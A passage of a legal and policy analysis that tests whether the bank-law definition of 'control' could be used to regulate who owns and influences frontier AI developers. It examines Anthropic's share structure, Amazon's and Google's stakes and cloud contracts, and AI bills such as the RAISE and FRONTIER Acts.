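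Microsoft also doesn't consolidate OpenAI in its accounts, so the presumption based on consolidation doesn't apply. It uses the equity method, which the Board considered in 2019 as a trigger for a presumption of control and rejected. If the Board had adopted that trigger, Microsoft would be presumed to control OpenAI whatever votes its shares carry. Under the actual rules, Microsoft could be anything from a controlling company to one that triggers no tiered presumption, depending on terms in OpenAI's charter.

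### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only Class A was for sale to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, sets out the rights of each class.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except as the law requires | Same as Class A |
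| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their job is to help keep the company to its public purpose. The trust can elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board, so it meets the director-election test. It also meets the 25 percent test because it holds every share of a class of voting stock.

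The Act, however, covers a trust only if it is a business trust or can last for generations. The Trust's stated aim is the long-term benefit of humanity, so an early end date would be surprising, but confirming this would require checking the trust agreement. If the agreement required the Trust to end within 25 years, the Act might not cover it, even if it still chose most of Anthropic's directors.

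The founders' company, which Anthropic calls the Founder LLC, also has control. Its single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. If Class F is a separate class, the LLC has all of it. If Class F and Class A form a single class because they vote together, the LLC has a negligible percentage of the shares but 50.1 percent of the votes, and the rule uses the higher figure. The LLC doesn't meet the director-election test, because its votes elect only the minority of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose.

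So Anthropic has two controlling companies, the Trust and the LLC, as the Act allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company, that they can overrule the Trust if the employees join them, and that the Trust takes over once enough founders leave. If that is right, the Trust's control is weaker than its power over directors suggests, at least for now. A bank regulator would still supervise the Trust and the LLC as equals, because the tests don't rank controlling companies.

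One complication favors the founders but doesn't change the result. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes shares held by two charities under irrevocable proxies. The bank rule exempts a proxy only if it is short-term and revocable, so Amodei would control those shares. If he is a director or senior manager of the LLC, they would also count toward the LLC's stake, raising it slightly above 50.1 percent.

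### Amazon and Google

Amazon had 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock after the public offering, and Google had 13.4 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, takes these figures from the final prospectus. All of their shares are Class N, so neither company can vote on directors. The law requires that holders of nonvoting stock get a vote on some matters, but this doesn't normally make the stock voting under the bank rule.

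Both investors hold well under one-third of total equity. Class A and Class N shares have the same economic rights, so each investor's fraction of the shares is a fair estimate of its fraction of the equity, provided that no other class of stock has a claim on that equity. Amazon also has notes that, if all were converted, would bring its holding to about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6 percent. Even if the Board treated the notes as equity, Amazon would be nearly ten percentage points below the limit.

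But under look-through, nonvoting shares can still give an investor a voting stake if they can convert into voting shares. According to Anthropic, Class N stock "will generally convert" to Class A when its holder transfers it to an unaffiliated third party. The bank rule makes an exception for shares that gain votes only after certain dispersed sales, but Anthropic's conversion terms are broader, because Amazon could sell its whole block to one ally.

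Unless Anthropic's charter or its agreements with the two investors add the missing restrictions, the bank rule would treat Amazon and Google as if they already held Class A shares. Their percentages can be estimated as follows:

1. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 percent of the total, which makes the total about 13.3 billion.
2. Subtracting Amazon's shares and Google's 1.77 billion leaves at most about 9.6 billion Class A shares. The true number is lower if other companies also have Class N stock.
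3. Amazon's stake is 1.94 ÷ (9.6 + 1.94), or 16.8 percent. Google's is 1.77 ÷ (9.6 + 1.77), or 15.6 percent.
4. With its notes included, Amazon's stake is 3.48 ÷ (9.6 + 3.48), or 26.6 percent.

These percentages are higher than the investors' fractions of all the stock because the rule leaves out the shares that everyone else could convert. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters had bought 147 million additional Class A shares. If the prospectus figures don't include those shares, each percentage falls by 0.2 or 0.3 points, but no result changes.

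Google would be in the highest tier, and Amazon would have legal control. Amazon's notes may not count toward its stake, because it can convert them only while it has 12 percent or less of Anthropic, and it already has more. But Lichtenberg reports that Amazon "chose not to waive" this cap for the offering, which implies that it could have. The Board refused to exclude conversion rights just because they depend on a future event, and it would be even less likely to exclude a right that the investor could exercise by waiving a cap.

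"Control" is an odd word for Amazon's position. Even if all its notes were converted and its shares could vote, Amazon would have only about 13 percent of the votes, because the Founder LLC would still have 50.1 percent. The 26.6 percent figure comes from counting shares instead of votes.

Anthropic's contracts with its investors already limit ownership, though for a different purpose or by a different measure than the bank rule. Fortune (2026) reported from court documents that Google could own no more than 15 percent of Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), if a $10 billion share purchase would have taken Google past a contractual threshold, Google would have bought fewer shares and provided the rest of the money through a note. Under look-through, using a note might have changed little, because the note could also count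 toward Google's stake.

Google's stake may be larger than 15.6 percent under the bank rule. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Anthropic blacked out those targets and several conversion prices in the agreements it filed. The filed agreements therefore don't show how many more shares Google could receive. A bank regulator would see the full contracts, but competitors and the public could not repeat its calculation.

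### Cloud contracts and control

If look-through applies, both investors exceed the limits on business dealings by a wide margin. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and at least about $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. It must pay these amounts whether or not it uses the computing power. These average $11 billion a year for Amazon and about $16.5 billion a year for Google.

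Those sums are large relative to Anthropic's expenses. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. That implies adjusted costs of about $15 billion for the quarter, or $60 billion a year at that rate. Amazon's average would be about 18 percent of the annual figure and Google's about 28 percent, both well above the limit in every tier.

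These figures are estimates, since the spending probably won't be even and adjusted costs leave out some expenses. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026) puts compute and infrastructure at 55 percent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $9 billion, but doesn't divide that spending among suppliers. Still, the estimates could be far off without changing the result, because Amazon's $11 billion a year would be below the highest tier's 2 percent limit only if Anthropic's yearly expenses exceeded $550 billion.

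The money flowing the other way is harder to classify. Many customers buy Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. EconoTimes reports that these marketplaces accounted for 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024, 47 percent in 2025 and about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026. The split among the three companies is unknown, but at least one must account for a third or more of the 2026 share, which is about 14.7 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

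A cloud marketplace that sells Claude bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic's relationship with the cloud company probably helps generate this revenue, because customers often prefer to buy through an account they already have. Anthropic could argue, as GMAC could have about car buyers, that the revenue comes from the people who use Claude. Counting all the revenue also overstates Anthropic's dependence, because it could keep some of those customers if a marketplace dropped it.

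Suppose Anthropic and its investors added one clause letting Class N stock convert only after the kinds of sale that the bank rule permits. Look-through would no longer apply. Amazon's voting stake would drop from 26.6 percent to zero, and Google's from 15.6 percent to zero. Neither would be in any tier, so the limits on business dealings and contract rights would not apply to them. Both would hold less than one-third of total equity, and the Act would presume that they lacked control.

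Amazon and Google would still sell Anthropic the same computing power and resell its model to the same customers. An investor with only nonvoting shares and less than a third of total equity triggers no tiered presumption, however large its cloud contract, so raising Anthropic's yearly commitment to Google from $16.5 billion to $165 billion would not change the result.

The bank rule can leave this gap because a bank seldom needs one particular shareholder to keep its main business running. A frontier developer depends on enormous amounts of computing power, which few companies can supply. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's prospectus warns that the cloud companies may prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". A supplier that owns shares could slow the training of a new model by delaying a delivery of chips, without casting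 a vote.

That power has limits. Anthropic buys from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it has some room to make them compete for its business. AIStockWire also notes that Anthropic can end each of its minimum-spending deals with the three if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it. But a company can't easily use that right if it has nowhere else to run its models that month.

The Board could still find a controlling influence from the facts. The footnote in its 2020 rule on suppliers that are hard to replace and necessary for core functions describes the cloud companies rather well. But the Board would have to overcome the Act's presumption of noncontrol and explain what policy the supplier could direct. A supplier that can stop a company from operating can't necessarily choose its products or its chief executive, although it may be able to do both by threatening a stoppage.

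Google's revenue targets raise a similar problem. A covenant requiring Anthropic to reach a certain revenue could be a limiting contractual right, but Anthropic apparently only risks losing funding if it misses a target. It can still delay a new model for safety reasons, though doing so could cost it up to $30 billion in funding. The bank rule's lists of contract rights weren't written with such a condition in mind, and Google wouldn't trigger the presumption anyway because it has no votes.

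Broadcom, a chip company, has a smaller role, but it is a supplier, creditor and shareholder of Anthropic. Rijo describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for rent on chips. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom also took part in the $26 billion private share sale that accompanied the public offering. If its shares carry no votes and can never gain them while Broadcom or an ally holds them, all three ties would not count under the tiers.

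### Founders who own shares in their own names

SpaceX owns xAI, the AI developer founded by Elon Musk. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that SpaceX is the company that files with the securities regulator, while Anthropic's prospectus names a subsidiary called SpaceXAI. A parent with a majority of a subsidiary's voting shares meets the 25 percent test, so the Act would apply to SpaceX if xAI were a bank. SpaceX would then have at most five years to give up either the bank or its rocket business.

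The Act would not apply to Musk as an individual, even if he owned every share of SpaceX directly. If he instead owned them through another company, or through a long-lasting trust, that company or trust would control both SpaceX and xAI.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share classes use the same basic device as Zuckerberg's and Musk's, which is stock that lets a founder outvote the public. Anthropic's seven founders hold their Class F stock through an LLC, so the LLC is a controlling company. If a single founder owned that stock personally, with the same 50.1 percent of the votes, there would be no controlling company. Because the Act's test depends on legal form, it is stricter on seven founders who must agree with one another than on one founder who can decide alone.

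Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta through shares with ten votes each. Meta develops its AI models itself, so there is no parent company to regulate. To the extent that Zuckerberg owns the shares personally, there is no holding company either. But an entity through which he held a quarter of the ten-vote class would be a holding company if that class elected directors separately, or if the entity's shares came to a quarter of both classes combined.

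Another company run by the same founder could also count as having control. Suppose that Tesla, where Musk is chief executive, had 5 percent of SpaceX's voting shares. Under the attribution rule, Tesla would control SpaceX if Musk had 40 percent, but not if he had 50 percent of every voting class, even though his own control would then be greater.

A law modeled on the Change in Bank Control Act would cover individuals such as Musk and Zuckerberg, but it would not apply to a founder who had control of the company from the start.

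### What competition authorities concluded

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft and OpenAI under British merger law, which recognizes several levels of control. The lowest is material influence over a company's policy. De facto control is a higher level, where one company in practice determines the other's policy without a majority of the votes. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. Because Microsoft had not moved to a higher level of control, the CMA could not investigate the partnership as a merger.

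At that time Microsoft had a right to a share of OpenAI's profits instead of ordinary voting stock. So the CMA found influence in a relationship where there was probably no voting stake for the Board's tiers to apply to. The Board might have looked at total equity instead, because it can count a right to profits as equity. But Microsoft later put its stake before the restructuring at 32.5 percent, just below one-third, on an as-converted basis and excluding OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

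The British test can cover more of the relationship than the bank rule. The CMA looks at shareholdings, board representation and commercial arrangements together when it judges influence. In this case it considered OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power, and that this dependence had recently lessened. Under the bank rule, the same contract counts only once the investor has 5 percent of the votes.

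But the CMA's method was slow, and its result was rather hard to predict. The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023 and took about 15 months to decide. It did not have to explain exactly how much dependence on computing power would amount to de facto control, so an investor planning a similar deal could learn from the decision what kinds of facts matter, but not where the limit is. The Board's 2 percent threshold may be arbitrary, but an investor can quickly calculate whether a deal would exceed it.

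The CMA reached a different conclusion about Google and Anthropic in November 2024, finding that Google had not acquired material influence. This matches the result under the bank tests if Google's shares count as nonvoting, but not if look-through puts Google at 15.6 percent. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's $121.3 billion commitment to Google starts in 2026, after the CMA's decision. With so much more business between the companies, the CMA might decide differently today.

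*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It reported that the cloud companies had obtained, to varying degrees, rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The report raised concerns about competition but did not decide whether any investor controlled a developer.

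Under the bank tests, the consultation rights generally would not matter, and the rights of control would matter only for an investor with enough votes. The FTC staff used no voting threshold, so they could describe a nonvoting investor's power, but their description doesn't give a regulator a way to decide when that power becomes control.

The newer figures make the spending requirements look more important than they did in 2025. Microsoft had funded $11.9 billion of its commitments to OpenAI by June 2026, and earned about twice that from OpenAI in the preceding year. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least six times as much with Amazon. The cloud companies have to build and run data centers to earn this revenue, so it isn't an ordinary return on their investment. But it gives each investor a strong interest in where the developer buys its computing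 power.

The FTC staff also warned that a cloud company could obtain sensitive technical and business information from a developer with which it competes. Anthropic now acknowledges part of this risk in its prospectus, which, according to Lichtenberg, says that the marketplace arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". This information could help Google price its own models against Claude, but it would not help Google run Anthropic, so the problem would fall to competition law even under a much better definition of control.

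## Which parts of the definition would transfer

The Act's definition of control works partly because of other features of bank law and policy. A bank needs a charter, which is a government license, so there is rarely much doubt about which companies are banks. The Board can read an investor's contracts and examine its accounts. Congress listed what a controlling company must do and had a clear policy of separating banking from commerce. Lawmakers who borrowed the definition for frontier AI developers would have to supply most of this themselves.

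### What AI developers have instead

Developers need no charter, so the laws that cover them identify them by the computing power they use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It adds duties for "large" developers, whose yearly revenues, including their affiliates', exceed $500 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A large developer will then have to file a statement naming certain owners before it can operate a frontier model in the state. Unlike a charter, this registration sets no standard that the owners must meet.

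A definition based on training also leaves a gap, much as the Act's definition of a bank leaves out some industrial loan companies. A company that buys a finished model and only runs it isn't a developer under the New York law, because it hasn't trained a model. An ownership rule would need to cover companies that acquire a model as well as the company that trained it.

The federal government came closer to licensing in 2026, though of a product rather than an owner. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The administration later cleared a broad launch.

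New York's law assigns supervision to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the office within 72 hours, and large ones must regularly send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require the largest developers to hire licensed outside verifiers, who could see unredacted records and question staff. These verifiers are the nearest equivalent to bank examiners, but they would assess safety practices and might never need to read a shareholder agreement. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's latest action as its referral to House committees on July 23. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

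AI law has no equivalent of the separation of banking from commerce. Google trains frontier models and also sells advertising and cloud computing. If lawmakers copied all the consequences the Act attaches to control, Google would have to choose between its models and most of its other business. Congress could decide to require that, but it shouldn't do so accidentally by borrowing a definition.

### What an ownership rule would be for

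The right threshold depends on the purpose of the rule. Suppose a chip company has 8 percent of a developer's votes.

If the purpose is to trace responsibility, the developer should have to name the chip company. After a model causes serious harm, a court or regulator needs to know who could have prevented it. A list of owners costs little to file, so a 5 percent threshold is reasonable even though most owners listed will have no control. The list is useful only if the regulator can check for nominees like those BCCI used.

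If the purpose is to keep unfit owners out, a threshold of 8 percent is probably too low. A review of an investor's finances, competence and honesty is intrusive, so it makes sense only for someone who can steer the developer.

A rule against capture by one interest would have to account for the chip company's other ties to the developer. As one shareholder among many, the company can't make the developer serve its interests, but it may be able to if it also makes most of the chips the developer needs. A threshold based on votes alone will either miss such owners or, if set low enough to include them all, cover hundreds of harmless ones.

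### Control in AI laws and bills

The AI laws already depend on a concept of control. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, and the RAISE Act uses nearly the same words. Neither law defines control or specifies how many votes or what contract rights amount to it.

The definition of control can decide whether a developer has the heavier duties. Suppose a start-up trains a frontier model and has $60 million in revenue, and a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue holds 30 percent of its votes. If 30 percent counts as control, the two are affiliates and the start-up is a large developer, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. If control requires a majority, the start-up isn't a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a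 2026 amendment replaced the computing-power test for large developers with the revenue test, so the undefined word now matters more. If the law set the line for control at 25 percent of the votes, the start-up would clearly be a large developer.

The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly, which is probably a drafting mistake. The bill doesn't define "control" in its list of definitions either.

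New York's law and the federal bill both require large developers to disclose their owners. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum commentary on the bill, welcomes the prospect of finally seeing who is operating at the frontier. A privately held developer must list everyone who has held an interest of 5 percent or more in the past five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50 percent, so the list may be empty. Amazon and Google would have appeared on Anthropic's list while it was private, but would not now that it is publicly traded, because their stakes are far below 50 percent. Even the founders' company might not appear, because its single share carries a majority of votes on general matters but no right to profits, and the texts don't explain whether an "interest" means votes or money.

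Securities law partly fills this gap by requiring large holders of a public company's voting stock to report their stakes. That requirement doesn't cover nonvoting stock, the kind Amazon and Google hold. A better list would use a 5 percent threshold for both private and public developers and show votes and economic interests in separate columns.

The federal bill contains no test of who may own a developer. Its registry requires disclosure but gives no ground for rejecting an owner, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, describes no such test elsewhere in the bill. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whoever owns the developer. If that power works, it somewhat weakens the case for strict ownership limits, because the government wouldn't have to rely only on screening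 owners to prevent harm. But emergency orders would expire after 45 or 90 days unless renewed, whereas an owner can steer a developer for years.

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency, unlike the broader bill the governor had vetoed. Leaving "control" undefined does limited damage in such a law, but it would do much more in one that required owners to get approval.

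### How the Volcker Rule borrowed control

Congress reused the Act's definition of control for another purpose when it added the Volcker Rule to the Act in 2010. The Federal Register's *Prohibitions and Restrictions on Proprietary Trading* (2020) explains that the rule generally bars a "banking entity" from trading for its own profit and from owning or sponsoring hedge funds and private equity funds, which the regulations call "covered funds". A bank's affiliates are also banking entities, so the rule extends to companies the bank controls.

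Some foreign investment funds came under the ban by accident, through the following steps:

1. A bank may control a covered fund that it lawfully sponsors, which would make the fund a banking entity. The regulators therefore excluded covered funds from that term.
2. Certain funds sold only outside the United States were not covered funds, so this exclusion didn't help them.
3. Abroad, a fund's sponsor often chooses most of the fund's directors. A foreign bank that sponsored such a fund could therefore meet the director-election test.
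4. The fund then became a banking entity itself, and the ban on trading applied to it, although trading is what many funds exist to do.

A fund in Frankfurt that sold only to German savers could face heavier duties under an American law than a similar fund in New York.

The regulations took effect in April 2014. In July 2017 the banking agencies promised not to enforce the ban against these funds for a year, and later extended the promise to 2021. A permanent exemption took effect in October 2020. The agencies did not change the definition of "banking entity" because it was in the statute. Instead, they used their power to exempt activities, which required them to find that the exemption would promote both the safety of banking entities and the country's financial stability. Because the funds were still banking entities, the agencies also had to exempt them separately from the requirement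 to run compliance programs.

The rule also borrowed its definition of a covered fund from exemptions in the Investment Company Act. Morgan Lewis' *Volcker Rule Amendments* notes that the definition covered many vehicles besides the hedge funds and private equity funds that Congress had in mind. The 2020 amendments added exclusions for venture capital funds, funds that make loans, and vehicles that manage one family's wealth.

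Borrowing a definition also ties two laws together. Ropes & Gray's *Two Major Bank Regulatory Final Rules with Asset Management Impact* (2020) covers the new control rule and the Volcker amendments in one alert because both affect banks' involvement with investment funds. Commenters had asked the Federal Reserve to separate its general concept of control from the Volcker Rule's definition of a banking entity. The Federal Reserve kept its control rule close to the proposal and did not separate the two.

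The director-election test correctly classed the Frankfurt fund as controlled by the bank, which chose most of the fund's directors. The problem was the trading ban attached to that classification. An AI law could create a similar problem if it required every affiliate of a frontier developer to publish a safety framework. A data center builder that trains no models would have to publish one if the developer had bought 25 percent of the builder's voting shares to finance construction.

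Lawmakers can reduce this risk by deciding on the consequences before writing the definition, and by letting the regulator correct the definition by widening or narrowing it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them.

### A verdict on each tool

Suppose Congress wanted to screen the owners of frontier AI developers and prevent any single interest from capturing a developer. Under its law, anyone who controlled a developer would have to give notice, pass a fitness review and accept conditions, but could keep their other businesses. The rest of this section assesses how well the parts of the bank definition would work in such a law.

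| Tool | Verdict | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent line | Usable if changed | Count votes instead of shares |
| Director-election test | Usable as it is | None |
| Controlling influence | Usable if changed | Cover unused power expressly, and publish decisions |
| Look-through | Usable if changed | Use current prices where there is no maximum |
| Attribution | Usable if changed | Treat the individual as the controller |
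| Total equity | Usable if changed | Replace book value with sale value |
| Tiers | Usable if changed | Consider ties together |
| Business thresholds | Unsuitable | Replace with a test of dependence |
| Limiting contractual rights | Usable if changed | Add computing and model access, and protect safety terms |
| Noncontrol presumption | Usable if changed | Require full disclosure first |
| Two-year exit rule | Usable if changed | Include supply contracts |
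| Passivity commitments | Usable if changed | Promise only what a regulator can check |

### Votes, directors and individuals

The 25 percent threshold needs a different way of counting. Under the bank rule, Amazon's stake in Anthropic could count as 26.6 percent even though its shares would carry only about 13 percent of the votes if converted. A rule meant to identify who can steer a developer should count the votes an investor could cast on directors and other major decisions. It should count a class of shares separately only if that class elects directors or makes such decisions on its own.

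Nobody has shown that a 25 percent threshold works better than 20 or 30, but investors need a number they can check before they buy. The damage from a badly chosen number depends on how much changes when an investor crosses it. In bank law, an investor at 24.9 percent may have no new duties, while one at 25 percent may have to sell its main business. If an AI law instead required disclosure of contracts at 10 percent and a fitness review at 25, a small error in either number would matter much less. The regulator could also record which investors had changed a developer's decisions and use that evidence to revise the numbers after five years.

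The director-election test would transfer unchanged. It correctly identifies the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose power over directors doesn't depend on how much stock they own. But the requirements that come with control would have to suit such bodies. A bank holding company must be able to put money into its bank in a crisis, whereas a trust with no financial interest in a developer may have no money to contribute. The law could reasonably require such a trust to show that its trustees are competent and independent.

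A controlling influence test is worth having because no list can cover every arrangement, but only a standing agency could apply it. Congress should write "has the power to exercise" into the statute, to avoid repeating bank law's fifty years of argument over "exercises". The agency should publish its reasons in every case, including those it settles informally, with trade secrets removed. Otherwise the law would soon depend on private staff advice, as bank law did before 2020.

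The Bank Holding Company Act does not cover individuals, which would be a serious defect in an AI law but is easy to fix. The RAISE Act defines a person to include individuals and groups acting in concert. Under that definition, a founder who owns most of a developer is a controller, whether the founder holds the shares personally or through a company. The attribution rule could then add the founder's personal shares to those of companies the founder runs, and treat the founder as the controller of all of them. The bank rule's exemption for managers who hold a majority would be unnecessary.

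A notice requirement that applies only to purchases would still miss founders, who usually have control from the start. The law could also require existing controllers to file when their company begins training its first model above the computing threshold. The company's power has changed by then, and founders would face the same fitness review as a buyer, although they might resent having to pass it to keep a company they built.

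### Options, equity and the supply of capital

Look-through would help with AI developers because they often raise money through notes that convert into shares. But the bank rule counts the maximum number of shares an investor could get, which doesn't work for a note with no minimum conversion price, because the number keeps rising as the share price falls. Suppose a developer has 1 billion shares worth $50 each, and an investor holds a $2 billion note that converts at 20 percent below the market price. At today's conversion price of $40, the investor would get 50 million shares, or 4.8 percent of the company. If the share price halved, the investor would get 100 million, or 9.1 percent.

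An AI law could use the current price for such notes and require a new calculation at each funding round. Giving investors 60 days to file after they cross a threshold would also meet the Board's objection that a price change could make an investor a controller overnight.

The total equity test is a poor measure of ownership at a company with heavy losses. Suppose losses have reduced the book value of a developer's common stock to zero, and an investor holds $3 billion of its $8 billion of preferred stock. The bank formula gives the investor 3/8, or 37.5 percent, of total equity, even though the investor's shares would convert into only 12 percent of the company. The 37.5 percent figure is enough for a presumption of control.

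Lawmakers could instead ask what the investor would receive if someone bought the company. At a price of $100 billion, the investor would convert its shares and take $12 billion, or 12 percent. At $6 billion, the preferred holders would take everything, and the investor would get $2.25 billion, or 37.5 percent. The percentage would rise as the developer got into trouble, when a large investor's demands are hardest to refuse. The price would have to come from the stock market or the latest funding round. Both are imperfect, but either would reflect the investor's position better than a book value of zero.

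Investors would probably object that any such law would discourage investment, as many did when the Federal Reserve proposed its control rule. Other commenters feared that looser standards would concentrate ownership of banks. The Board expected no major effect on investment or concentration, because its rule mostly followed existing practice. No such practice exists for AI, so an AI law would pose a greater risk to investment.

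The size of that risk depends mainly on the consequences for owners. Naming a 5 percent owner on a form should deter almost nobody, but making Amazon choose between its retail business and its AI investments would remove billions of dollars of investment. Amazon and Google have invested heavily without votes, so limits on voting power may deter less capital than investors suggest. Limits on their supply contracts could deter much more, because those contracts are part of what they get in return for investing.

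A presumption of noncontrol would reassure ordinary investors. A pension fund with 6 percent of a developer could rely on it if the fund had disclosed all its contracts with the developer. The presumption shouldn't protect a supplier the developer depends on, even if the supplier has no votes.

### Contracts, exits and promises

The principle behind the tiers, that an investor with more votes should be allowed fewer other ties, would apply to a developer as well as to a bank. But an AI law should also cover investors who, like Alder at its largest stake, are just below every limit. It could presume control if an investor reached half of the limit on any two ties. Alder would then trigger the presumption, because its 22 percent of the directors and its business worth 1.9 percent of expenses are both more than half of the limits of 25 and 2 percent.

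Investors would design their deals around this rule too. If an investor gives up a veto to avoid a presumption of control, the law has still reduced the investor's power. Avoidance defeats the law only when the investor keeps the same power in a form that the rule doesn't count, as when it gives up votes but remains the developer's main supplier of computing power. Regulators would still need the controlling influence test for such cases.

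The limits on business dealings don't suit AI developers. One cloud company can account for a fifth of a developer's costs, so a cloud company that invests in the developer would usually exceed a 2 percent limit, even if the developer could replace it as a supplier.

The list of limiting contractual rights should also include rights to suspend a developer's computing power, delay the release of a model, or decide who may use one. A company could also hold the only license to sell a developer's model, or store its only working copy, without owning any shares. These rights give power through access, so they should count at any level of ownership if they let the holder direct the developer's main decisions.

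An AI law should add some safety terms to the bank rule's list of permitted terms. Under the bank rule, a contractual right to block the release of any model that fails an agreed safety test would probably be a limiting right, since it restricts what the company can sell. Investors would then have a reason to leave safety terms out of their contracts. A developer's promise to follow its published safety framework is easier to permit, because the RAISE Act already penalizes large developers that don't follow theirs and the bank rule allows a promise to obey the law. An AI law could also permit vetoes that only prevent a developer from weakening its framework, as long as the investor can't use them to obtain anything else.

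The two-year exit rule presumes that control outlasts a partial sale. An AI law should extend this rule to anyone whose control came from a controlling influence. It should also account for contracts, because a cloud company that sells its shares but keeps a ten-year supply agreement may have as much power in the third year as in the first. New York's list of owners from the past five years would help a regulator find such cases.

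Passivity commitments could work for fund managers, who will hold shares in several developers as more of them go public. The regulator should ask for promises it can check from votes, nominations and invoices. A general promise not to influence a developer would be hard to enforce without examiners, and it would be nearly worthless from a supplier that influences the developer just by setting delivery dates.

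### Removing the voting trigger for critical suppliers

An AI law could drop the bank rule's 5 percent voting threshold for suppliers that are hard to replace. It would then presume that a company controls a developer if the company supplies something the developer needs for its core work and a replacement would take more than six months.

Consider Cedar, a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in yearly expenses. None of the suppliers below has any votes.

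| Supplier | Yearly sales to Cedar | Time to replace | Presumption under the 2020 rule | Presumption after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with 14% of Cedar's stock, all nonvoting | $5 billion | 18 months | No | Yes |
| Cloud company with no shares | $3 billion | 12 months | No | Yes |
| Local electric utility | $300 million | No alternative | No | Yes |
| Maker of security software | $4 million | 9 months | No | Yes |
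| Data-labeling firm | $200 million | 2 months | No | No |

Under the change, the first cloud company is presumed to control Cedar, as intended, but so are a utility and a small software vendor. The designer of the chips that both cloud companies use is not, because it sells nothing directly to Cedar, even though it may have more power over Cedar than the utility does.

It would also have a side effect much like the Volcker Rule's. Suppose the second cloud company supplies four other developers on similar terms. The law would presume that it controls all five, which would put them under common control and make them affiliates of one another. If the RAISE Act used this definition, a developer with $40 million in revenue could count as a large developer because it rents computers from the same company as Cedar.

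A minimum size would remove the smallest vendors. If the presumption required sales of at least 10 percent of expenses, or $2 billion a year, only the two cloud companies would remain. But a small supplier can sometimes stop a developer's work as effectively as a large one, so a minimum would also exclude some suppliers with real power. The law could instead exempt suppliers that must serve every customer at published prices. That would exempt the utility, which can't threaten to cut off Cedar to change Cedar's plans, but not the software maker.

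A second condition could narrow the rule further by requiring the supplier either to own at least 5 percent of Cedar's stock, voting or not, or to train frontier models that compete with Cedar's. The first cloud company would meet this condition through its shares, while the second would meet it only if it trained competing models. The software maker would fall outside the rule. This version fits the aim of preventing capture fairly well, because each company still covered would have both a means of pressuring Cedar and a reason to do so.

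If the second cloud company owns no shares in Cedar and has no competing models, an ownership law is a poor fit for it. Its owners' fitness has little to do with Cedar's problem, which is that Cedar could lose access to the computers before it found others. A rule on supply contracts could require 12 months' notice before a cutoff and forbid the supplier from making service conditional on changes to Cedar's models. The supplier might charge more in return, but neither it nor the four other developers would have to become affiliates of Cedar.
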